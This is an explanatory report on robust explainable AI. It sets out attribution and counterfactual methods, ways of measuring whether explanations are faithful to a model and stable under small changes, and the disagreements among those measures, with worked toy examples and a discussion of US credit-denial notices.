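# Robust Explainable and Interpretable AI: What the Term Covers and How It Differs from Plain Interpretability

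## What does "robust" add to "interpretable" and "explainable"?

Interpretability research, often called explainable AI or XAI, tries to make a model's behaviour understandable. To judge how far people can rely on an explanation, work labelled "robust" also asks whether it is true of the model and whether it still holds after a change that should make no difference. "Robust explainable and interpretable AI" has no agreed definition, and some researchers use nearly the same words for a different aim, which is to build models that resist disturbance and are easy to understand.

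### Models, predictions and explanations

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to data. A bank's model might take features such as an applicant's age, the loan amount and the loan's duration, and return a prediction, "accept" or "deny". During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until the predictions match known examples closely enough.

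Some early AI systems could show the reasons for their conclusions. MYCIN, a 1970s research prototype for diagnosing blood infections, could list the hand-written rules that led to a diagnosis. A deep neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, has no such rules to list. It passes the input through many layers of simple arithmetic, and although engineers can read every parameter, no single one corresponds to a reason. Researchers call such a model a black box.

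An explanation is an account of why a model gave an output or how the model works. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as a decision to refuse an applicant. A global explanation covers the whole model, including which features matter across all applicants and whether each one raises or lowers the chance of refusal.

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, usually to a black box. In a model that is interpretable by design, such as a decision tree with a few yes-or-no questions, the structure itself is the explanation. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), Longo, Brcic and colleagues report that many applications favour such trees, but that extracting one that is both simple and accurate from a black box is an open problem.

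Funders now define the field more broadly. *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)*, a funding call from the British public research funder UKRI, closed in October 2026 and lists both routes along with others. These include mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, and work that examines the steps a system takes, including its written reasoning and use of tools. Mechanistic methods usually start from an existing network, so they count as post-hoc by the definition above, and a researcher can describe a mechanism wrongly just as a heat map can mark the wrong pixels.

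### Two words without settled meanings

Some authors use "interpretable" and "explainable" to name the two routes, while others define the words differently. *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025), a survey, uses "interpretable AI" for models that are understandable from the design stage and "explainable AI" for techniques that make results understandable, but then sets the distinction aside. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), another survey, calls a model interpretable if its working is obvious from its structure or if it highlights some link between inputs and outputs. It calls a model explainable if the model, or a simpler stand-in for it, can describe what drives its decisions in rules, answers to questions or similarly rich forms. This survey also goes on to use the words interchangeably.

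Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, sorts the literature into three positions. The first is that interpretable models are also explainable, because a model with a transparent mechanism can explain its outputs by default. The second is that explainable models are interpretable, but not every interpretable model yields a valid explanation. The third treats the words as synonyms. Zhong proposes defining interpretability as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something, and explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account of it. Both definitions depend on the observer, and Zhong does not offer them as measurement scales.

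Specialists don't agree on the definitions either. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people from companies and universities who work on explaining language-processing systems, and found no consensus on how to define the two terms or tell them apart. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, goes further, arguing that this ambiguity helps some of XAI's defenders stay "strategically flexible" when critics press them. That claim is polemical, but the ambiguity does create a practical problem, since two papers can both report progress on explainability and have measured different things.

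In this report, "interpretable" and "explainable" refer to the same field, which has two approaches, "post-hoc" and "interpretable by design." For explanations from either approach, plausibility is how convincing they seem to people, and faithfulness is how accurately they represent what the model does.

### How the common methods work

Much of the research on robustness concerns two kinds of local post-hoc explanation. An attribution scores each feature's importance to one output. A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have to differ to change the model's decision. Below, f(x) is the model's output for an input x with features x₁ to xₙ.

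The input gradient is the simplest attribution. The score of feature i is the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ at the input, which is the rate at which the output changes as xᵢ increases slightly and the other features stay fixed. These derivatives take little computation in a neural network. For an image, the scores form a heat map over the pixels, called a saliency map.

Integrated gradients uses derivatives along a path instead of at a single point. The user picks a baseline b, an input meant to represent the absence of information, such as an all-black image. The method averages the derivative for feature i along the straight line from b to x and multiplies that average by xᵢ − bᵢ. The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), the difference in output between the input and the baseline.

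LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) needs no derivatives. It generates many altered copies of the input, such as a sentence with some words missing, and collects the model's prediction for each. It then fits a simple model, typically a linear one with few terms, to those predictions, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of that simple model are the scores.

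SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) uses a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings. Starting with no features, it adds them one at a time and scores each by how much the output changes when it is added, averaged over every possible order. Stand-in values for the absent features usually come from background data. Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, so general-purpose versions of SHAP estimate the average from a sample.

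The scores can differ widely even for a toy model. If f(x) = x₁ × x₂, the input (2, 3) gives an output of 6. The input gradient is (3, 2), because the derivative for each feature is the value of the other, and LIME with small alterations gives about the same. Integrated gradients from the baseline (0, 0) gives (3, 3), and so does SHAP with zeros for absent features. All four answers are correct by their own definitions. The gradient and LIME measure the effect of a small change in each feature, while integrated gradients and SHAP divide the output of 6 between the two features.

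Counterfactual explanations work by search. Leofante (2023), in *Robust Explainable AI*, a talk on the subject, uses a fictional applicant aged 30 who asks for £15,000 over 24 months and gets a refusal. The counterfactual is that a request for £10,000 would have succeeded. Formally, if a classifier M puts the input x in class c (0 or 1), the method looks for the nearest input x′ in the other class:

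minimise d(x, x′) subject to M(x′) = 1 − c

where d is some measure of distance. Most methods solve an easier version, which is to minimise ℓ(M(x′), 1 − c) + λ·d(x, x′). The term ℓ is a penalty that shrinks as the prediction nears the desired class, and λ sets how heavily distance counts. If the model is differentiable, a computer can lower this sum step by step.

### Clear, true and dependable

Plain interpretability requires that a person can understand an explanation of a model. "Robust" adds the requirements that the explanation be true of the model and that it hold under irrelevant changes. An explanation can be very easy to understand and still meet neither of these.

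Longo and colleagues recall a classifier that recognised pictures of horses by a copyright watermark that many of those pictures carried. If an attribution for such a model highlighted the horse's head and legs, any viewer could follow it and most would find it convincing. It would also be false, because the model would still predict "horse" if the horse were removed, but not if the watermark were. The explanation would be plausible but unfaithful, and discovering this would require testing the model itself rather than looking at the heat map.

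An explanation can also be true for only one input. In another of Leofante's examples, the applicant learns that £10,000 would be acceptable, asks for £9,900, and is refused again. The advice was accurate only for exactly £10,000, but a reasonable person would have taken it to mean "£10,000 or less", and in that sense it was wrong.

Attributions can have the same defect. The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) is a straight line with a tiny ripple, and its output never differs from x by more than 0.01. Yet its gradient is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which equals 11 at x = 0 and −9 at about x = 0.003. Both values are exact, but relying on either would badly mislead a user about the function over any longer stretch, where the output rises at a rate of about one.

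People who use explanations at work seem to want them to be both accurate and clear. In 15 interviews by Dhaini and colleagues, specialists named faithfulness and simplicity as the main requirements for a useful explanation, and 73% expressed low satisfaction with their current methods. Because the sample is small, that figure is only a rough indication.

### What may vary

An "irrelevant change" can affect any of several things around an explanation. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mishra, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) calls an explanation method robust if its explanations remain the same or similar under certain scenarios, which it sorts by what changes.

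| What changes | What stays the same | Typical causes | Example with a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input, slightly | The model, and its prediction or nearly so | Drift in the data, or an attacker | Two applicants with almost equal incomes get very different advice |
| The model | The input, and the model's general accuracy | Retraining, new data, a different type of model, or an attacker | An applicant raises their income as advised, and the updated model still refuses |
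| The settings of the explanation method | The model and the input | An analyst's choices, such as the number of altered copies in LIME | Two analysts give different reasons for one refusal |

The toy model f(x) = x₁ × x₂ illustrates the last row. Moving the baseline for integrated gradients from (0, 0) to (1, 1) changes the scores at (2, 3) from (3, 3) to (2, 3). The two features were tied and now the second ranks higher, although the model and the input are the same. Mishra and colleagues limit this category to the settings of a given method, but it extends naturally to switching methods. In the toy model, switching to the plain gradient ranks the first feature higher.

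Research has covered the three scenarios unevenly. Of the 14 studies in the survey's table, five vary the input, six vary the model and three vary the settings. Only two of the 14 are about counterfactual explanations.

The column for what stays the same matters as much as the column for what changes. An explanation should change when the model's reasons change, so a robustness test makes sense only if there is good reason to think they have stayed the same. An unchanged prediction is weak evidence of that, because a bank's model could refuse one applicant because of the loan amount and a very similar one because of the loan duration. One study in the survey's model category tests whether explanations change when they should. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network with a randomly initialised copy, which has learned nothing, and checked whether the saliency maps changed. Some methods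 fail this test because their maps stay the same.

Leofante divides the threats to counterfactual explanations into three kinds, slightly differently from the survey. First, the model may change over time. Second, several equally accurate models may reach their predictions by different processes and so lead to different advice. The third is noisy execution, in which a person follows the advice imprecisely, as the applicant with £9,900 did. Noisy execution fits the survey's scheme only loosely, because the recommended input changes rather than the original one.

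Authors also use different words for these ideas. Mishra and colleagues found that "sensitivity" and "robustness" were used for much the same thing, and "stability" for dependence on a method's settings. They proposed using "robustness" for all of these, but usage still varies. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) defines the robustness of an explanation only by how much it varies when the input changes. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) takes a broader view, with axioms that also cover redundant features, model updates and shifts in the data.

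Stability here means that similar inputs with similar predictions receive similar explanations. Explanation robustness is broader and means that an explanation holds when the input, the model or the explanation method changes in ways that should not matter. Model robustness means that predictions hold under small or adversarial changes to the input or under a shift in the data. The rippled line shows that a model can be robust without having stable explanations, because near any point its output barely changes while its gradient swings from 11 to −9.

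### Two readings of the label

"Robust" can therefore describe the explanations or the model, and the history of the label contains both readings.

An early example of "robust" describing the model is a symposium held at MIT on 20 November 2018. The symposium invited work on attacks and defences for neural networks, as well as visualisations and interpretable modelling (MIT Quest for Intelligence, *Robust, Interpretable Deep Learning Systems*, 2018). MIT's events calendar listed it as a symposium on "Robust, Interpretable AI". MIT News' *3Q*, an interview with the opening speaker, Aleksander Madry, defines the two adjectives separately. A robust system is reliable in most situations and can withstand outside interference, and an interpretable one lets people understand the reasoning behind its decisions. Both definitions describe the system, and the interview does not discuss whether explanations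 are robust.

According to Madry, Tommi Jaakkola showed in a talk that developers can train a network to be locally linear while it stays flexible overall. Where a model is linear, its gradient is constant, so an attribution that is correct at one point is also correct at nearby points.

Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, combined explainability and robustness in a funding call titled "Explainable and Robust AI". According to Ideal-ist's *Explainable and Robust AI (AI Data and Robotics Partnership) (RIA)*, a page that tracks the call, the European Commission cancelled a first version worth €30 million in November 2023, on the day it was due to open. Ideal-ist records that a second version ran from April to September 2024 with a budget of €15 million. The Commission received 131 proposals and selected three for funding. It had added generative AI to the new version and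 conceded that explaining the outputs of such systems is "normally not possible with current explainable AI methods".

The call describes trustworthy AI as both robust and able to explain itself, but each project needed to contribute to only one of two outcomes, better robustness or better explainability. Two projects from the same wider group of calls do specialise in this way. AIXPERT is building a platform mainly for explainability and accountability, though robustness is among its aims, according to *Building trustworthy, explainable and accountable AI across models* on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. RobustifAI, also described on CORDIS, is developing methods to make generative AI robust.

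*Robust Explainable AI* (2025), a short book by Leofante and Wicker, is the clearest statement of the view that "robust" describes the explanations. It shares its title with an earlier talk by Leofante, and its two main chapters cover the robustness of counterfactual explanations and of saliency-based ones. The publisher describes Robust Explainable AI as a rapidly growing field that holds explanations to high standards of robustness. The publisher also writes that existing methods may give completely different explanations for similar events, and concludes that such explanations do not capture the model's decision-making and "thus cannot be trusted".

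That inference does not always hold. The gradient of the rippled line changes completely between neighbouring points because the function's slope does, and it gives that slope exactly at each point. An unstable explanation may result from a bad method, or it may accurately describe an erratic model. To tell which, a researcher needs to check the explanation against the model in a way that does not rely on stability.

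## When does an explanation represent the model faithfully?

An explanation is faithful if it is true of the model. Researchers can test this only indirectly. They use the explanation to predict the model's behaviour, change the input or the model, and check whether the prediction was right. Many such tests exist, and two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

### Why looking at an explanation is not enough

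In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that confusing faithfulness with plausibility is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may base a legal decision on reasons the model never used.

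Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness. People who already understood the model would not need an explanation, and people who don't understand it can only rate how convincing the explanation seems. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg reject tests that compare an explanation with evidence marked by humans. Such tests measure whether the model reasoned as people think it should.

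They also reject the idea that an explanation must be faithful if it helps users perform better. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights more and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

In real data, too, one explanation can match human judgment better than another but represent the model less faithfully. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven language datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. One dataset consists of film reviews, which a network classified as positive or negative almost perfectly. The network's attention weights, which it uses internally to combine information from different words, matched the human markings best, with an agreement score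 of 0.417, against 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random scores. But LIME was better at finding the words that the network depended on. Deleting its top-ranked words lowered the network's confidence by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.129 for the words ranked highest by attention.

Any test of faithfulness needs some assumption that connects a model's reasoning to its behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg found three in the literature, and each fails for some models:

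- **Models that make the same predictions reason in the same way.** Suppose income and tax paid always rise together among a bank's applicants. A model that uses only income and a model that uses only tax could then agree on every applicant, yet faithful explanations of them should differ.
- **A model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs has reasoned similarly.** This turns stability into a condition of faithfulness. By this standard the gradient of the rippled line, f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x), is unfaithful, although it is exactly right at every point.
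- **Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently.** Heat maps depend on this. It fails for f(x) = x₁ × x₂, where the effect of each feature depends on the other.

Because such failures are easy to construct, researchers have kept publishing counterexamples to explanation methods. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive. An explanation simplifies the model, so it must lose some information, and they call a strictly faithful one a "unicorn". They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, and whether it is faithful enough for the intended use.

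### Three ways to put a number on it

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure for attributions. It starts with a perturbation I, which lists how much to subtract from each feature. If the attribution φ gives each feature's effect per unit, it predicts that the output will fall by φ·I, the sum of each score times the amount subtracted from that feature. Infidelity is the average squared gap between this prediction and the actual fall:

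infidelity = E[(φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

E is the average over perturbations drawn from a distribution that the tester chooses. Infidelity is low, which is good, when the scores predict how much the output changes.

The choice of perturbations matters a great deal, even for a function as simple as f(x) = x₁ × x₂. At the input (2, 3), the gradient is (3, 2), while integrated gradients gives (3, 3). The integrated gradients scores are shares of the output, so dividing them by the feature values gives the effects per unit, (1.5, 1).

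| Perturbation | Actual fall | Fall predicted by the gradient | Fall predicted by integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set x₁ to 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Set x₂ to 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Set both to 0 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

If the test removes one feature at a time, the gradient has an infidelity of 0 and integrated gradients has 9. If the test always removes both features, the gradient has 36 and integrated gradients has 0. If all three perturbations are equally likely, the lowest infidelity any attribution can have is 4, because no pair of scores can predict a fall of 6 for each feature alone and also for the two together.

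Yeh and colleagues proved that several well-known methods minimise infidelity for some choice of perturbations. The gradient is the best attribution for vanishingly small changes to single features, and SHAP is the best for removing sets of features with a particular weighting. A ranking of methods by infidelity therefore partly reflects the choice of perturbations. They also tested attributions on images of handwritten digits by removing square patches. An attribution designed to minimise infidelity for these perturbations scored 0.46, compared with 1.20 for SHAP and 2.38 for the gradient, which they note is expected.

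DeYoung and colleagues' two measures apply to rationales. A rationale is a set of features, usually words, offered as the reason for an output without individual scores. Let m be the probability that the model gives to the class it originally predicted, and let R be the rationale:

sufficiency = m(x) − m(R alone)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without R)

Sufficiency measures how much confidence the model loses in its prediction when given only the rationale. Despite the name, a low value is good, because it means the rationale can support the prediction by itself. Comprehensiveness measures how much confidence the model loses when the rationale is removed. A high value is good, because it means the prediction depends on the rationale.

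A tester applies these measures to an attribution by taking the top-ranked features as the rationale. The tester also has to limit the rationale's length, because one that included the whole input would have perfect sufficiency but give the user no information. DeYoung and colleagues either used the average length of the human rationales in each dataset or averaged the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

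### How exact measures can disagree

Suppose a lender's model computes the score 0.6 max(x₁, x₂) + 0.4 x₃, where x₁ and x₂ are alternative proofs of income and x₃ is a clean payment record. Each feature equals 1 if the applicant has it, and removing a feature sets it to 0. An applicant with all three scores 1.

| Rationale | Score with only these features | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without these features | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
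|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x₁} | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| {x₃} | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| {x₁, x₂} | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| {x₁, x₃} | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

{x₁} ranks above {x₃} on sufficiency, because one proof of income supports more of the score than the payment record does. The order reverses on comprehensiveness, because removing one proof of income does not lower the score while the other remains. The two measures also rank the longer rationales differently. Every number in the table is exact, so these differences do not come from noise or poor estimation.

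Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that infidelity has the same problem. They built a model with four yes-or-no features, along with three attributions for one of its outputs. A different attribution scored best on each of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

Such reversals also occur with trained networks. In DeYoung and colleagues' results, gradients score better than attention on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets, but attention scores better on sufficiency in five of them. Most of these reversals involve small gaps. On the film reviews, for example, the sufficiency scores are 0.097 for attention and 0.112 for gradients. The top ranking is more consistent, with LIME first on both measures in six of the seven datasets. This may overstate LIME's faithfulness, because LIME fits its scores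 to copies of the text with words missing, much like the altered texts in the test.

### Is faithfulness one thing?

Shanklin and colleagues describe any test of this kind by three choices: which altered inputs to run through the model (the comparisons), which responses count in the explanation's favour (the assessment), and how to combine the results into one score (the aggregation). Infidelity, for example, compares the input with many randomly perturbed versions, measures the squared gap between the output change implied by the attribution and the actual change, and takes the average.

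Small differences in these choices can matter. Comprehensiveness improves only when deleting the top-ranked features lowers the model's confidence. Another measure, the prediction gap on important features, adds random noise to those features instead and improves when confidence changes in either direction. A rise in confidence therefore improves the prediction gap but worsens comprehensiveness.

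Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in this form and conclude that faithfulness is "incompletely specified". A faithful explanation is accurate about the model, but accuracy requires a definite claim, and a list of important words isn't one. A reader could take the list to mean that the prediction depends on those words or that those words are enough to produce it. In the lender's model, {x₁} is a good answer under the second reading but a bad one under the first. On this view, we settle a disagreement between measures by asking which claim the user needs to be true.

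Different users need different things from an explanation. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the mathematical definitions, links comprehensiveness to avoiding false positives (named features that don't matter) and sufficiency to avoiding false negatives (features that matter but aren't named). A loan applicant who acts on a false positive wastes effort. A scientist looking for leads in a model of protein interactions can weed out false positives, but a false negative might hide a discovery.

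The argument that all these measures share one idea of accuracy has a weakness. Shanklin and colleagues include only tests that compare the model's outputs on different inputs. They mention the rival view that an explanation is faithful only if it matches the computation inside the network, but they include no tests based on it. The agreement they find may therefore partly reflect which tests they included. They limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales.

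### Credit-denial notices in the United States

Shanklin and colleagues apply their account to US credit decisions, where the law requires faithful explanations. A creditor that refuses an application must send a notice with the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of the rules requires these reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but does not prescribe a method for choosing them.

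Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for choosing which factors to name in the notice sent to a refused applicant. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and uses a variant of SHAP to divide the difference in their scores among factors such as credit history. The notice then names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues ask whether the purpose of the notice justifies two of the choices in this method.

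One choice is the reference profile. The bank's researchers allow several, but their illustration uses a strong applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold. The lender has to explain in the notice why it refused the applicant instead of approving them, and should show them where they fell short. One of the regulator's example methods uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score.

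The other choice is how to treat factors that act together, and no option is clearly right in this setting. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The SHAP variant assigns 2 to each interacting factor, so a notice that lists the top two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named one. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

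Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail when factors are redundant, as in max(x₁, x₂). If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither appears important.

The case only partly supports Shanklin and colleagues' view. The purpose of the notice narrows the choice of reference but doesn't settle how to rank interacting factors, and that ranking can determine what the applicant reads. Shanklin and colleagues also leave the assessment and aggregation for future work.

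### Unreliable measures and unnatural inputs

Other researchers see the disagreements as a reason to distrust some of the measures. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which found some of them "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also cite a 2020 study by Tomsett and colleagues, which applied reliability tests from psychology and found that different measures for saliency maps do not capture the same notion of fidelity.

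The two views are compatible. The lender's example shows that measures can disagree without any error, so better measurement alone cannot remove every conflict. But a measure can also test its intended claim poorly, and the usual way of removing features is a strong reason to worry about this.

When most of the words in a review are deleted or part of a photograph is blacked out, a model trained on whole reviews and photographs may react to the strangeness of the input as well as to the missing information. This makes some of DeYoung and colleagues' results hard to interpret. On a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, sufficiency for LIME was −0.154, so the model was more confident when it saw only the selected words than when it saw the whole text. The rest of the passage may have contained contrary evidence, or the model may behave erratically on fragments, and the score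 does not show which.

Subhash and colleagues stress that the choice of baseline, the value that replaces a removed pixel, also has a significant effect on the result. If the baseline is black, removing a black pixel changes nothing, so a test can't detect that a model relies on a dark region. Yeh and colleagues add that deleting scattered pixels removes little information, because the neighbouring pixels still show what was there, so they removed whole squares.

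In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a different remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester removes the top-ranked features throughout the dataset, trains a new model on the altered data, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained on inputs with gaps, such inputs are no longer unlike its training data.

This requires training a new model for each explanation method and each fraction of features removed. Testing four methods at five fractions takes 20 training runs, even without repeats to average out chance. DeYoung and colleagues reuse the existing model, which takes far less computation but again tests the model on unnatural inputs.

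ROAR also has a conceptual weakness, because the retrained model is not the one that the explanation describes. In the example of income and tax, an attribution that gives all the credit to income is faithful to a model that uses only income. Under ROAR, the tester removes income, the new model learns to use tax, and accuracy stays the same, so the faithful attribution looks worthless. ROAR tests whether the named features hold information that the rest of the data lacks, which can differ from whether the original model used them.

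### Tests with a known answer

Adebayo and colleagues' 2018 sanity checks avoid the problem of removal by changing the model instead of the input. According to Subhash and colleagues, Adebayo's team compared a trained network's saliency maps with those of copies in which they had randomised every layer, a single layer, or progressively more layers starting from the output. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which have no real link to the images.

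SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM responded strongly to the shuffled-label test, as they should. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and Grad-CAM builds a coarser heat map. Guided Backpropagation, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT gave visually ambiguous maps that could mislead a user. Adebayo and colleagues suspected that some methods partly act as edge detectors. Others multiply the gradient by the image, so it remains visible in the map whatever the network has learned.

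These checks showed why a sensible-looking map is weak evidence, but later results make it less certain which methods pass and which fail. Yeh and colleagues repeated the randomisation test on an image network, changing only its final layer. When they kept the plus and minus signs of the scores, the maps from before and after the change had rank correlations of only 0.10 to 0.18, and every method passed. When they dropped the signs, the correlations for the standard methods rose to between 0.57 and 0.62, so the result depended heavily on how the scores were processed.

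Some similarity may also be legitimate in that version of the test, because the earlier layers still detect the same shapes. The test can expose an explanation that ignores the model, but passing it doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful, since a method that produced fresh random numbers for every network would also pass.

Another way to get a known answer is to build a model whose reasons are known in advance. Yeh and colleagues made pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. They trained one network on pictures where the two always agreed, and it came to rely on the image. For the other, they swapped in an image of the wrong class 60% of the time, so it learned to rely on the caption. They confirmed this by showing the networks one half at a time. The caption network, for example, was 98% accurate with only the caption and no better than chance with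 only the image.

Sixteen people then looked at explanations of both networks from four methods and guessed whether each network relied on the image or the caption.

| Method | Infidelity | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Attribution that minimises infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

The order is the same in both columns, and Yeh and colleagues take this as support for their measure, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Each method received 32 guesses, so the first three percentages correspond to 15, 16 and 17 correct answers, which is what random guessing would produce. Only the last method stands out, and it had a large advantage because Yeh and colleagues defined infidelity here by removing the left or right half of the picture, the same distinction that people had to make.

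The study shows that common attributions can fail to convey even a very simple fact about a network, and that an attribution built around the user's question can convey it. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to user studies largely does not apply here, because participants had to say what the network relied on and the experimenters knew the answer.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that some attributions can't be used to answer the questions people commonly ask of them. The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its average output at the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of single features,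 each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

A model with one feature is enough to see the problem. Take the input t = 1 and the baseline t = 0, and compare two models:

A(t) = t

B(t) = the smaller of 3t and 2 − t

Both models give 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any method that satisfies completeness must give the feature a score of 1 in both. But raising t slightly above 1 increases the output of A and decreases the output of B. If t were an applicant's income and the output their chance of a loan, the applicant would need to earn more under A but less under B to improve that chance, even though income has the same score in both models.

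The general theorem concerns a user who wants to decide between two possible behaviours of the model near an input, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". The user sees only the attribution. Specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly choosing the second when that is true. Both refer to the worst case over all the models under consideration. The theorem states that

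specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the attribution and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The proof requires the baseline to lie at least partly outside the range of feature values the user is asking about. It also requires a class of possible models rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with simple straight-line pieces outside it, as ordinary neural networks of reasonable size can. Then for any local behaviour and any score, some model in the class has both. The score depends on the model's behaviour far away at the baseline, so it may carry no information about the model's behaviour nearby.

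The attribution in the example is correct as a measure of the difference from the baseline. It has zero infidelity for both models if the only perturbation is a move to the baseline. The mistake is to infer from it what a small change would do. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patient survival, an inference that does not hold in general.

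The theorem concerns the worst case, and real training may rarely produce awkward models like B. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues analysed a very simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with a drawn at random, and showed that under certain conditions the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether each feature's attribution revealed the direction of the feature's effect, and whether it revealed if the feature mattered at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on both tests. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but were also about as good as guessing on images. The image test was demanding because it concerned individual pixels.

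The theorem does not rule out faithful explanations in every case. If the model is linear, most attribution methods describe it correctly. For a small enough change to one feature, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to that feature, but the change may have to be very small. On the rippled line, the gradient of 11 at x = 0 is a good guide for only about a thousandth of a unit.

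For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. To learn whether a higher income would help an applicant, a user can run the model on copies of the application that differ only in income. In their experiments, they ran 20 copies per feature and used the results as the correct answers when judging the attributions. This works for any model the user can run, but the user has to know the question in advance, and the number of runs grows quickly when features interact. Trying 20 values of one feature takes 20 runs, while trying every combination for three features takes 8,000.

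## How is the stability of an explanation measured?

Researchers measure stability by explaining an input, changing the input slightly, explaining the new version and measuring how much the explanation has changed. Unlike a test of faithfulness, this compares explanations with each other rather than with the model's behaviour. Researchers have to choose the altered inputs, a measure of distance between explanations, and whether to report the worst case or the average. Any of these choices can change whether a method is judged stable.

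### Why the prediction must stay nearly the same

An explanation should change when the model's reasons do, so stability requires similar explanations only where the predictions are also similar. *On the Robustness of Explanations of Deep Neural Network Models* (Jyoti, Ganesh and colleagues, 2022) likewise does not require similar explanations when the prediction changes drastically. Some researchers speak of "sensitivity" instead, and low sensitivity means high stability. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) uses "stability" in a different sense, calling an explanation stable if adding a few features to it rarely changes the prediction.

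A small change to the input can change the prediction. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, added random noise of up to 0.05 to an image's pixels, and the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%. A stability test on such copies would mostly reflect changes in the network's prediction.

This makes some published results hard to interpret. In *How Reliable and Stable are Explanations of XAI Methods?*, Ribeiro, Cardoso and colleagues (2024) disturbed the test data from a diabetes dataset until most of their models did worse. One neural network's accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.57. They compared feature rankings from before and after, and concluded that all but one of the explanation methods were sensitive to the disturbance. But the models were behaving differently by then, so the new rankings may have been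 correct.

Most measures require only that the predicted class stays the same. This is a weak condition, because a model's confidence in a class can fall from 0.99 to 0.51 without changing the class.

### Two worst-case measures

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the local Lipschitz estimate. Let φ(x) be the attribution for input x, and let ‖v‖ be the length of a list of numbers v, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The estimate is

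L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x

A value of 100 means the explanation can move 100 times as far as the input. The formula does not limit how much the prediction can change. It relies on a radius ε small enough that the prediction barely changes, and later versions add an explicit limit.

Nobody can check every point in a continuous region, so a computer has to search for the worst one. Some features, such as yes-or-no answers, also can't meaningfully change by a tiny amount. For such data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give a finite-sample version, which takes the maximum only over other test-set examples within ε of x. This version is trivial to compute and uses only real examples, but it misses any instability between them.

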